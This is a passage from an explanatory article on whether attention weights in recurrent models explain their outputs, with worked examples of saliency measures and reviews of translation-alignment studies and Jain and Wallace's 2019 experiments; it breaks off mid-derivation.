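# Do attention weights explain a sequence model's output, and why do they often match input saliency?

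## How attention works in a recurrent model, and how input importance is measured

Attention is a component of neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. For each output, it gives every input position a weight between 0 and 1. The weights sum to 1, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of what it has computed at those positions. Researchers introduced attention to machine translation in 2014. The weights are easy to display as a heat map over the text, and many people read the map as an explanation, for example that a model classified a review as negative because it attended to the word "dull". Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019.

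The dispute began with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. They were the dominant sequence models from 2011 until transformers, the design behind current language models, started to displace them in 2017. The problem is still easiest to see in recurrent models, because a typical one has a single set of attention weights for each output.

### From words to hidden states

A recurrent model first looks up an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that gradient descent adjusts during training like every other parameter. An encoder then reads the embeddings in order and produces a hidden state, another list of numbers, at each position.

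In most of the early work on this question the encoder was an LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". As Dive into Deep Learning's *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)* sets out, an LSTM carries an internal memory from word to word and controls it with three gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The network also computes candidate content from the same two ingredients. Then, for each entry in the memory:

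new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

hidden state = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose that at some word the old memory holds 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the candidate is 0.5. The new memory is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85, of which 1.8 comes from the old memory. The current word helps set the gates, but the content that the hidden state passes on comes mostly from earlier words.

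Many encoders run two LSTMs, one from each end of the text, and join their states at every position. The hidden state at "good" in "not good at all" can therefore contain information from all four words. Jain and Wallace (2019) point out in *Attention is not Explanation* that the model computes its attention weights from hidden states that every word may have influenced, but a heat map displays those weights over the original words.

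### How a decoder weighs the hidden states

A translation model has a second network, the decoder, which writes the output one word at a time. Its hidden state, s, depends on what it has written so far. Before attention, the decoder received only one fixed-size vector from the encoder. Dive into Deep Learning's *The Bahdanau Attention Mechanism* explains that this vector is too small to hold a long sentence, let alone a book chapter. Attention gives the decoder access to all the encoder's hidden states, h₁ to hₙ, at every step.

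The model starts by computing an attention score for each input position i:

aᵢ = sᵀWhᵢ

Here W is a table of numbers that the model learns, and the multiplication turns the two vectors into a single number. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) called this the "general" score in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. They also tried a plain product of the two vectors, without W, and a small network that takes both vectors as input.

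Next the model turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

If three positions have scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0, their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to about 10, so the weights are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights. A weight can be very close to zero but never exactly zero.

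The weights then produce the context vector, which is the weighted average of the hidden states:

c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

Finally a small network N takes the context vector together with the decoder state, and gives a probability to every word in the output vocabulary:

p = N([c, s])

*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) uses this version of the model to study how attention develops during training. Gradient descent reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log p(correct word) over the output words. A probability of 0.5 for the correct word adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

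The model learns its attention weights from the loss on the output words, without examples of correct weights to imitate. Every step from embedding to probability has a gradient, so this loss adjusts W, the LSTMs and the embeddings together. Luong and colleagues call the list of weights an "alignment vector", on the assumption that a translation model attends to the word it is translating, but the formula does not guarantee this. N receives s as well as c, so the model can predict some output words largely from what it has already written. For example, it can predict "of" after "in spite" with little information from the source sentence.

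### A classifier with attention

Much of the dispute concerns a simpler model, one that reads a text and gives a single probability, for instance that a film review is positive. It has no decoder. In the version that Snell and colleagues describe, a small network computes each attention score from the hidden state alone, aᵢ = vᵀReLU(Qhᵢ), where v and Q are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax gives the weights as before. The output is

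p = σ(wᵀ(α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ)) = σ(α₁wᵀh₁ + … + αₙwᵀhₙ)

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The model learns the vector w along with its other parameters. The two forms are equal because multiplying an average by w gives the same result as averaging the products.

The second form helps because it gives each position its own number, zᵢ = wᵀhᵢ, which is positive when the hidden state moves the output toward the positive class and negative when it moves the output toward the other. We call this number the position score, to distinguish it from the attention score. The model takes a weighted sum of the position scores and applies the sigmoid.

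Consider a review of three words, "pleasant, superb, overlong". Let the attention weights be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the position scores 1, 4 and −2. The sum is

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.3

and σ(1.3) is about 0.79. A heat map of this model would colour "pleasant" darkest by a wide margin. Yet "superb" contributes 0.8 to the sum and "pleasant" only 0.7. The weight is one factor of the contribution and the position score is the other, and the heat map leaves the second factor out. (With all the attention on "superb" the probability would be σ(4), about 0.98; Snell and colleagues use this kind of quantity, under the name of lexical probe, to measure what a model has learned about single words.)

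Even the contribution describes a position rather than a word. How much of the 0.8 is due to the word "superb" depends on how much of the hidden state at that position came from "superb", which can't be determined from the formula in a recurrent encoder.

### Gradient saliency

Input saliency is a score for how much an input word influences the output, and it is not read from the attention weights. One family of scores uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input, holding the parameters fixed, whereas training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.

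The output is a very non-linear function of the embeddings, but it is approximately linear close to any given input. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) uses the slope of this linear approximation to measure how sensitive the decision is to each number in a word's embedding. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes the resulting map as showing which words need to change least to move the class score most. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for the whole text.

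This produces one slope per number in the embedding, often several hundred per word. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two ways to combine them into one score per word. One takes the length of the gradient vector (the square root of the sum of the squared slopes). The other multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding, adds the products and drops the sign. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses this multiplication, known as gradient times input.

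The choice looks like bookkeeping, but it can decide whether attention and saliency agree. Return to the three-word review and suppose, to keep the algebra short, that each position score depends only on its own word, through a fixed vector u: zᵢ = uᵀxᵢ, where xᵢ is the embedding. Hold the attention weights fixed. The gradient of the weighted sum with respect to xᵢ is then αᵢu. Its length is αᵢ times the length of u, so this kind of saliency ranks the words exactly as attention does. Gradient times input gives |αᵢzᵢ|, which is 0.7 for "pleasant", 0.8 for "superb" and 0.2 for "overlong". The same model on the same text agrees with its attention weights on one definition of saliency and disagrees on the other. (The sigmoid multiplies all the gradients by one common factor and does not affect the ranking.)

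The simplification fails with a recurrent encoder, because a word also affects the position scores of its neighbours. The gradient for word i becomes a sum over all positions j, where each term is αⱼ times the effect of word i on zⱼ. A word whose own position receives almost no attention can therefore still have high saliency, if it affects another position that receives a lot.

Jain and Wallace take the derivative of the output with respect to the word's entry in a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. By the chain rule, this equals the gradient multiplied by the embedding, so their measure is a form of gradient times input. A word can change the output through the content of the hidden states or by shifting the attention weights. Jain and Wallace exclude the second effect by holding the weights fixed, because they wanted to know how much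 the output changes when a word changes slightly but the attention weights stay as the heat map shows them. That is a reasonable question about a heat map, but the score does not count a word whose main effect is to direct attention elsewhere.

### Leave-one-out

The other common score, leave-one-out, measures how much the output changes when one input word is deleted and the model is run again, which requires no calculus. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed a more general method that can erase words, phrases, single numbers in an embedding or hidden units inside the network. They looked for deletions that improve the model's decision as well as those that harm it, since an improvement points to something the model was wrongly relying on.

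If deleting a word from the three-word review leaves the other words' attention scores and position scores unchanged, softmax redistributes the deleted word's weight among them in proportion to their existing weights.

| Word | Attention weight | Position score | Contribution to the sum | Change in probability if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.09 |
| superb | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.13 |
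| overlong | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | +0.06 |

In the row for "pleasant", deleting the word raises the probability from 0.79 to 0.88, even though the word contributes a positive amount. Its large share of attention goes to the other two words, so "superb" rises from 0.2 to 0.67, "overlong" rises from 0.1 to 0.33, and the sum becomes 2.0. The probability increases because most of this attention moves from a mildly positive word to a strongly positive one. Leave-one-out includes this effect, which the gradient misses when attention is held fixed.

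So there is no single true importance to check attention against. Jain and Wallace say they do not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. These scores still have a definite meaning, because each measures how the output would change if the input were changed in a specified way.

### Measures of agreement and distance

To compare attention with saliency over thousands of texts, researchers usually use Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings match. Tau is the number of word pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (leaving ties aside). It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the table, attention ranks "pleasant" above "superb" above "overlong", while leave-one-out, going by the size of the change, ranks "superb" above "pleasant" above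 "overlong". The two measures put one of the three pairs in opposite orders, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

On long texts, two measures could agree on the few words that matter and still have a modest tau, a weakness Jain and Wallace acknowledge. The film reviews in one of their datasets average 179 words, and a review of that length has almost 16,000 pairs of words. Most of those pairs compare two unimportant words, whose order is nearly arbitrary on either measure.

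Total variation distance measures how far apart two output distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TVD(p, q) = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

The distance ranges from 0 to 1. Removing "pleasant" changes the probabilities of positive and negative from 0.79 and 0.21 to 0.88 and 0.12, so the distance is half of 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.09. With two classes, it equals the size of the change in either class's probability.

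For the distance between two sets of attention weights, Jain and Wallace use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(α‖β), which is the sum of αᵢ log(αᵢ/βᵢ) over all positions. Let m be the midpoint of the two sets of weights, (α + β)/2. Then

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when the sets are identical. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, for texts of any length. It reaches this maximum when no position has nonzero weight in both sets.

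The three-word review shows why it is useful to measure both distances. Changing the weights from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0, 0.55 and 0.45 takes all the attention away from "pleasant", which had most of it (softmax can get arbitrarily close to a weight of 0). The sum is still 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 2 = 1.3, so the total variation distance between the outputs is 0, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the weights is about 0.35, half of the maximum.

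### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether that example counts against attention depends on what an explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that earlier papers often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can easily meet one standard without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

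They argue that asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A heat map that highlights "superb" in a positive review looks right because a person would have picked that word, so a high rating is evidence about the person's reasoning rather than the model's.

Attention has a special claim to faithfulness because the weights are part of the computation, rather than fitted afterwards to explain it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method described as "inherently interpretable" must still be verified with the same tests as any other. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model itself loses something. Requiring verification seems right for the models described here. The weights accurately show how the model averaged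 its hidden states, but a heat map over words is read as further showing that the highlighted words determined the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this distinction to descriptions, in ordinary words, of what a language model is doing.

Since 2019, researchers have asked whether the attention weight on a word is a faithful explanation of the output. They have also asked why trained models so often put their largest weights on words with high saliency, when nothing in the loss rewards this.

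## Attention read as word alignment in translation, 2014 to 2019

The habit of reading attention weights as an explanation comes from machine translation, where people could already read word alignments in a similar way. Older statistical systems translated a sentence phrase by phrase and depended on word alignment, a record of which source word corresponds to which word of the translation. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes how programs such as GIZA++ learned alignments from large collections of translated sentences, using a family of algorithms that begins with IBM Model 1. Since a statistical system built each output phrase from one source phrase, its alignment could serve as an explanation of the translation. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, makes this point and calls it "tempting" to interpret attention in neural models too.

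Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention in terms of word alignment in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They called the part of the network that computes attention scores an "alignment model" and described each weight as the probability that an output word is a translation of a given source word. Their model translated English into French much better than a similar network without attention, scoring 26.75 against 17.82 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

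Bahdanau and colleagues printed the weights for four sentences as greyscale grids to show what the model had learned. Most of the large weights lay along the diagonal, because English and French word order is mostly the same. Where the order differs, the large weights lay off the diagonal. While writing "zone économique européenne" for "European Economic Area", the model attended to "Area" first and then moved back one word at a time. They concluded that the model aligns words correctly, but did not score the alignments.

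"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" treats a departure from word-for-word alignment in one of its attention grids as an advantage of the model. The model translated "the man" as "l' homme", and it attended to both English words while writing "l'". The form of a French article depends on its noun, so the model can't choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" from "the" alone. A large weight could therefore mean that a source word was the counterpart of the output word, or that the model needed it to choose the right form.

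Researchers soon read attention this way outside translation. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) trained a model to caption photographs, with an attention weight for each region of the image. They presented the weights as a way to visualise what the model "sees", and used them to understand its mistakes, such as a caption about a woman holding a clock. Others read attention the same way in medical prediction and text classification. These tasks usually have no reference alignment to check the weights against, but translation does, so researchers made the first systematic checks there.

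### Scoring an alignment

One French translation of "the man is asleep" is "l' homme dort". An alignment matrix has a row for each output word and a column for each input word. The weights here are invented, and the labels show the links a human annotator might draw.

| | the | man | is | asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l' | 0.50 (sure) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| homme | 0.10 | 0.80 (sure) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
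| dort | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 (possible) | 0.30 (sure) |

Annotators mark a link as sure when it is unambiguous and as possible when it is open to argument. "Dort" means "sleeps", so it corresponds to "asleep" and arguably also to "is". To compare attention with these links, researchers usually keep only the highest weight in each row. If A is the resulting set of links, S the set of sure links, and P the set of all links that are at least possible, then

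alignment error rate = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

The vertical bars count the links in a set, and ∩ means the links that two sets share. In the example, A links "l'" to "the", "homme" to "man" and "dort" to "is". Two of these links are sure and all three are at least possible, so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 3), or about 0.17. If the annotator had not accepted the link between "dort" and "is", the error rate would have been 0.33. The measure uses only the top weight in each row, so the weight of 0.40 between "l'" and "man" has no effect.

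Luong and colleagues say they were the first to score the alignments from attention as a whole. They used 508 English–German sentence pairs with human alignments, and forced their models to produce the human translation because the alignments apply only to that wording. The error rates ranged from 0.34 to 0.39, against 0.32 for a statistical program, the Berkeley Aligner. A combination of several models translated best but aligned words no better than the best single model, so better translation evidently did not require better alignment.

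### A model displaced by one word

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested six translation models from Edinburgh, which covered both directions between English and each of German, Czech and Russian. Each model produced a translation, which a statistical program called fast-align then aligned with the source sentence. Koehn and Knowles counted how often the source word with the highest attention was the one fast-align had chosen. They also added up the attention on the words fast-align had linked.

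In five of the six translation directions, the input word with the most attention matched the word alignment for 72.5 to 78.0% of output words, and the aligned words received about 60 to 65% of the attention. From German to English, the figures were 14.9% and 16.0%. In the grid Koehn and Knowles printed for this model, the large weights all appear one position away from where they should be. Yet the translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. They had also seen such a divergence under other data conditions, so a single odd training run does not explain it.

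Fast-align's mistakes may explain part of the disagreement in the other five directions, but they can't explain a drop from over 70% to 15%. A likelier explanation is that every hidden state in these models carries information from the whole sentence, as Koehn and Knowles mention. If the encoder passes the content of "man" on to the hidden state at "is", the decoder can get that content by attending to "is" while it writes "homme". Its attention would then score very badly against human alignments, although the weights would correctly show which hidden state it had used. Koehn and Knowles did not test whether this happened in the German–English model.

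A shift can also come from how researchers assign the weights to words. At each step the decoder takes the previous output word as input, computes the attention weights, and then predicts the next word, so researchers can assign the weights to either word. Luong and colleagues assigned them to the next word for one kind of attention score and to the previous word for the others. But Koehn and Knowles found a shift in only one of their six models, and a convention applied to all six would have shifted them all.

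### Nouns and verbs

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, asked whether departures from alignment are errors or help the model translate. They trained two LSTM models on 4.2 million German–English sentence pairs and compared the attention weights with human alignments for 508 sentences. One model used input-feeding, in which the decoder also receives its own combined output from the previous step, so that earlier attention can influence later attention. Its attention matched the human alignments more closely than the other model's, with an alignment error rate of 0.37 against 0.60; the rate for GIZA++ was 0.31. It also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.2 against 23.9 on the same sentences. A fairly small change in the decoder can therefore greatly affect how closely attention resembles an alignment.

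Ghader and Monz then sorted the output words of the input-feeding model by part of speech. On average, 54% of the attention for an output word went to the source words that annotators had linked to it. The share was 73% for numerals, 68% for nouns and 66% for adjectives, but 49% for verbs, 45% for pronouns and 36% for particles such as "off". Ghader and Monz write that most parts of speech fall below half, but in their table only five of the eleven do. The annotators had linked nouns to 1.1 source words on average and verbs to 1.2, so the human alignments don't explain why attention is more spread out for verbs.

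If attention to other words were simply a mistake, the model should predict verbs less accurately than nouns. To test this, Ghader and Monz compared the usual prediction loss for each output word with an attention loss, which is low when the linked source words receive most of the attention. For an output word with a single link, attention loss is −log of the attention on the linked source word, which gives 0.22 for "homme" in the matrix above and 0.69 for "l'". Attention loss was almost twice as high for verbs as for nouns, but prediction loss was lower for verbs. Nouns with higher attention loss also tended to have higher prediction loss, but this correlation was weak among verbs.

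When the model wrote a verb, the attention outside the linked words went partly to adverbs and negation (16%), auxiliary verbs (9%), subjects (9%) and objects (9%). A translator would also consult these words. Koehn and Knowles had suggested that a model may attend to a verb's subject and object because they help determine its meaning.

Ghader and Monz conclude that the model has to attend to such words to translate verbs correctly. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that attention outside the linked word is not associated with worse predictions for verbs. Verbs might be easier to predict from the words already generated. Punctuation also received 14% of the attention outside the linked word for verbs and 28% for conjunctions, which is hard to explain as useful context unless the hidden state at a comma summarizes the clause before it. Showing that the model needs these weights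 would require changing them and measuring how much the predictions worsen, as later experiments did.

Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, added a penalty to the training loss for attention that differs from a given alignment, which improved both alignment and Chinese-to-English translation. Other attempts had mixed results. Ghader and Monz point out that one of them worked well on e-commerce texts full of unfamiliar product names but had little or no effect on ordinary texts. They suggest that results vary because the penalty helps with nouns but makes the model lose useful context for verbs.

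### Alignments from saliency

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, raised the more basic objection that the model computes its attention weights before it chooses the output word. After "l' homme", the decoder in the example could continue with "dort", or with "est" as the start of "est endormi" ("is asleep"). "Dort" corresponds mainly to "asleep", and "est" to "is". The row of attention weights is the same whichever word the model writes, so it can't be the right alignment for both. A gradient avoids this problem because it is taken of the probability of one particular output word.

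They therefore computed alignments from gradient times input and kept the sign, because a source word that makes an output word less likely has a strong influence on it but is not its translation. In one German sentence, an unsigned measure linked "nur" ("only") to the English "should", although the reference translation omitted "nur". With the sign kept, the score for this pair was strongly negative. Because gradients can be very noisy, they also tried SmoothGrad, which adds small random changes to the embeddings, repeats the calculation (30 times here) and averages the results.

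They tested an LSTM, a convolutional model (which builds its hidden states from windows of neighbouring words) and a transformer. The table gives alignment error rates, in percent, for German to English, with the models forced to produce the human translation.

| Source of the alignment | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 42.8 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Attention, averaged over noisy copies | 47.3 | 40.2 | 55.8 |
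| Unsigned gradient | 41.0 | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Signed gradient times input | 47.5 | 33.1 | 77.7 |
| Signed gradient times input with SmoothGrad | 31.4 | 27.3 | 36.4 |

GIZA++ had an error rate of 21.0% on the same data. In all six translation directions tested, the LSTM's plain signed gradient aligned words less accurately than its attention, and the smoothed gradient aligned them more accurately. Averaging alone does not explain the gain, since it made the LSTM's attention less accurate. When the models generated their own translations, the LSTM's error rate fell from 33.6% with attention to 20.5% with the smoothed gradient, though the reference alignments for that test came from an automatic aligner. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019) also reports poor alignment from a transformer's attention, with error rates well above 50% when all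 the attention weights are averaged.

Ding and colleagues conclude that translation models do learn word alignments, and that attention is a poor way to recover them. The first conclusion is well supported, since they obtained good alignments without changing the models. But the results don't establish which score best describes what the model did. The plain gradient correctly measures how the probability responds to a very small change in the input, even where this looks nothing like a human alignment. SmoothGrad measures the response over a wider range of inputs, which may be more informative, but a lower error rate shows only that the alignments are closer to the annotators'. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment to judge saliency methods, because they could not tell whether an error came from the model, the method or an ambiguity in the alignment.

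### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

Li reviews several comparisons of this kind and concludes that attention and alignment are similar but not interchangeable. Even perfect agreement would not show that attention is a faithful explanation. Annotators align two sentences without knowing anything about the model, so agreement with their alignments measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The model may attend to the right source word and still predict the output mostly from the words already written, as with "of" after "in spite". The German–English model's displaced weights look wrong to a reader but may point to the hidden states that supplied the translation.

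In an artificial task, attention can align each output with the correct input without depending on what that input is. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, trained recurrent models with attention to replace each letter of a sequence with its number in the alphabet, so that B, A, C, A, D becomes 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. The trained models attended to the correct letter at each step. They then split every hidden state into a part that depends only on the position in the sequence, a part that depends only on the letter, and a remainder. The position parts were enough to reproduce the attention weights. The model attends to the fourth letter because it is writing the fourth number, whatever that letter is.

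The attention matrix for this task correctly shows which letter each number came from. The letter's identity matters only after attention is computed, when the model turns the attended hidden state into an output, so the matrix is not evidence that the model searched the input for a letter matching "1". In tasks where the correct alignment varies more between inputs, Aitken and colleagues found that the word-dependent part of the hidden state had more influence on attention.

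## The challenge of 2019: weak correlation with saliency and interchangeable attention weights

Text classifiers have no human alignments to check attention against, so Jain and Wallace compared it with measurements on the model itself. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain an output, they should correlate with saliency measures such as gradients and leave-one-out, and replacing them with very different weights should change the output. If the output stays the same, the replacement weights have an equal claim to be the explanation. Neither property held consistently in their recurrent models, and they concluded that people should not treat standard attention weights as explanations.

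### Twelve datasets and two encoders

Seven of the twelve datasets require a choice between two classes. Four consist of questions about a text. In the last, SNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For questions and sentence pairs, the attention scores depend on the question or the second sentence as well as on the hidden states. Jain and Wallace did not test translation or other encoder-decoder tasks, a limitation they acknowledge. They think people want explanations of classifiers more often than of translations.

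They trained each model with two main kinds of encoder. In the BiLSTM, a two-directional LSTM, each hidden state can mix information from the whole text. The averaging encoder passes each embedding through one small layer separately, so each hidden state contains information only from its own word. Both encoders have the same attention layer on top.

The table gives the mean of Kendall's tau between attention and each saliency score. A range means that the classes had different means.

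| Dataset | Task | Average words | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment of a sentence | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | sentiment of a film review | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| ADR Tweets | does a tweet report a drug's side effect? | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
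| AG News | world or business news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | diagnosis from a hospital summary | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | acute or chronic, from a hospital summary | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | missing name in a statement about an article | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 1 | question that needs one fact from a story | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
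| bAbI 2 | question that needs two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI 3 | question that needs three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | relation between two sentences | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank 68.5% of word pairs in the same order, compared with about 50% for two unrelated rankings. The share rises to about 83% for IMDB with the averaging encoder, but is only 54 to 57% for 20 Newsgroups with the BiLSTM.

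Jain and Wallace write in their abstract that attention is "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients. This fits their results on 20 Newsgroups, where the correlation was statistically significant in fewer than half of the texts, but it fits IMDB poorly, where the correlation was significant in almost every review. They point out that significance depends largely on the length of the text. For most of the classification tasks, it would be fairer to say that the correlation was modest but nearly always present.

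The largest gap between the encoders, 0.17 against 0.84 on bAbI 2, is also hard to interpret, because the 0.84 comes from a model without recurrence that answers most of the questions incorrectly. The BiLSTM answered only 48% of them correctly, and Jain and Wallace say that encoders without recurrence did markedly worse on question answering.

### What the choice of saliency score contributes

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, which could in principle have caused the weak correlation. Leave-one-out lets the weights change, so if fixing them were the cause, leave-one-out should agree with attention better than gradients do. In most rows of the table it agrees slightly less well, so the weak correlation must have another cause.

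The high figures for the averaging encoder are partly a matter of arithmetic. With this encoder each position score zᵢ depends only on word i, so the gradient contains αᵢ as a factor, as in the three-word review. So does leave-one-out. Let z̄ be the weighted sum of all the position scores. Deleting word i changes this sum by

αᵢ(z̄ − zᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

For "pleasant" the change is 0.7 × (1.3 − 1)/0.3 = 0.7. Both saliency scores therefore tend to be large where attention is large, whatever the model has learned. The averaging encoder shows how much agreement to expect when each hidden state is computed from one word. Its higher correlation isn't evidence that it learned more explanatory weights than the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's correlation is lower because its hidden states mix information from many words.

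### Noise from unimportant words

Jain and Wallace concede that noise from irrelevant words may lower tau, but they give two reasons to think that noise isn't the only cause of the weak correlation. First, gradients and leave-one-out correlate with each other better than either does with attention, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average (SNLI is an exception), and noise should have lowered that correlation too. Second, attention over the averaging encoder correlates much better with leave-one-out, although the texts contain the same irrelevant words.

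The second reason is weak, given the shared factor αᵢ. The first shows that the order of the less important words isn't random, since two saliency scores partly agree on it, but it doesn't show that attention and saliency disagree about the most important words. Jain and Wallace accept that attention and saliency might agree only on the top few words. They did not test this because they saw no good way to decide how many words to count or to correlate two lists that contain different words.

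Their own Diabetes results suggest that this gap is serious. When the model predicts diabetes, its output depends heavily on where it attends, as the experiments below show. Yet the mean tau between attention and gradients is 0.38 for the positive class and 0.47 for the negative class. A hospital summary of 1,858 words contains about 1.7 million word pairs, and only a tiny share of them include the few words that determine the diagnosis.

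The paper's best-known critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019, *Attention is not not Explanation*), called the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the experiments that replace the attention weights.

### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace first tested whether different attention weights would change the output by shuffling the existing weights randomly across positions. They kept the hidden states fixed and measured the total variation distance between the new output and the original. They repeated this 100 times for each text and plotted the median distance against the text's largest attention weight, because shuffling nearly equal weights would change little in any model.

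For many texts in which one word had a large weight, shuffling the weights hardly changed the output. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the test with a plain LSTM and also found little change on several datasets.

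*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), overstates the result in saying that shuffling affects the prediction only in rare cases. Jain and Wallace themselves write that alternative weights "often have modest effects", and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling could not easily preserve the output on the CNN questions.

### Searching for a different heat map

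A random shuffle may miss weights that would leave the output unchanged, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. For each text they looked for k new sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + (1/(k(k − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(new output, original output) ≤ ε for every set. Here α is the original set, the first sum rewards distance from it, and the second rewards variety among the new sets. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the larger number of possible answers makes the distance between outputs grow more easily. In practice they replaced the strict condition with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε and let gradient descent adjust the weights, while the rest of the network stayed fixed. For each text they reported the largest divergence among the sets that kept within the tolerance.

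For many texts, the divergence came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading. They expected such alternative weights to be harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on one word, but this tendency was weak.

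The search can succeed even when shuffling suggests that attention matters, as in the three-word review. Across the six possible orders of the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the median change in probability is about 0.15, which is substantial. Yet replacing them with 0, 0.55 and 0.45 leaves the output unchanged. Both results can hold because shuffling measures the effect of a typical rearrangement, while the search shows only that at least one harmless replacement exists.

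Two attention distributions can also diverge widely and still suggest the same explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in the question-answering examples, the search picked another occurrence of the correct word. One bAbI example reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Moving all the attention from one "garden" to the other would give the maximum divergence, but both heat maps would highlight the right answer.

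Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the new weights. In the film review, for example, nothing shows that the network could compute a large weight for "was" from its own hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this their main objection. Jain and Wallace also accept that a text may support several explanations and that attention gives one of them, but they would still want the model to highlight them all.

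### Why so many weights give the same output

With two classes, the model reduces the whole text to one number, the weighted sum of the position scores. Any set of weights that gives the same sum gives the same output. For the three-word review, the weights have to satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

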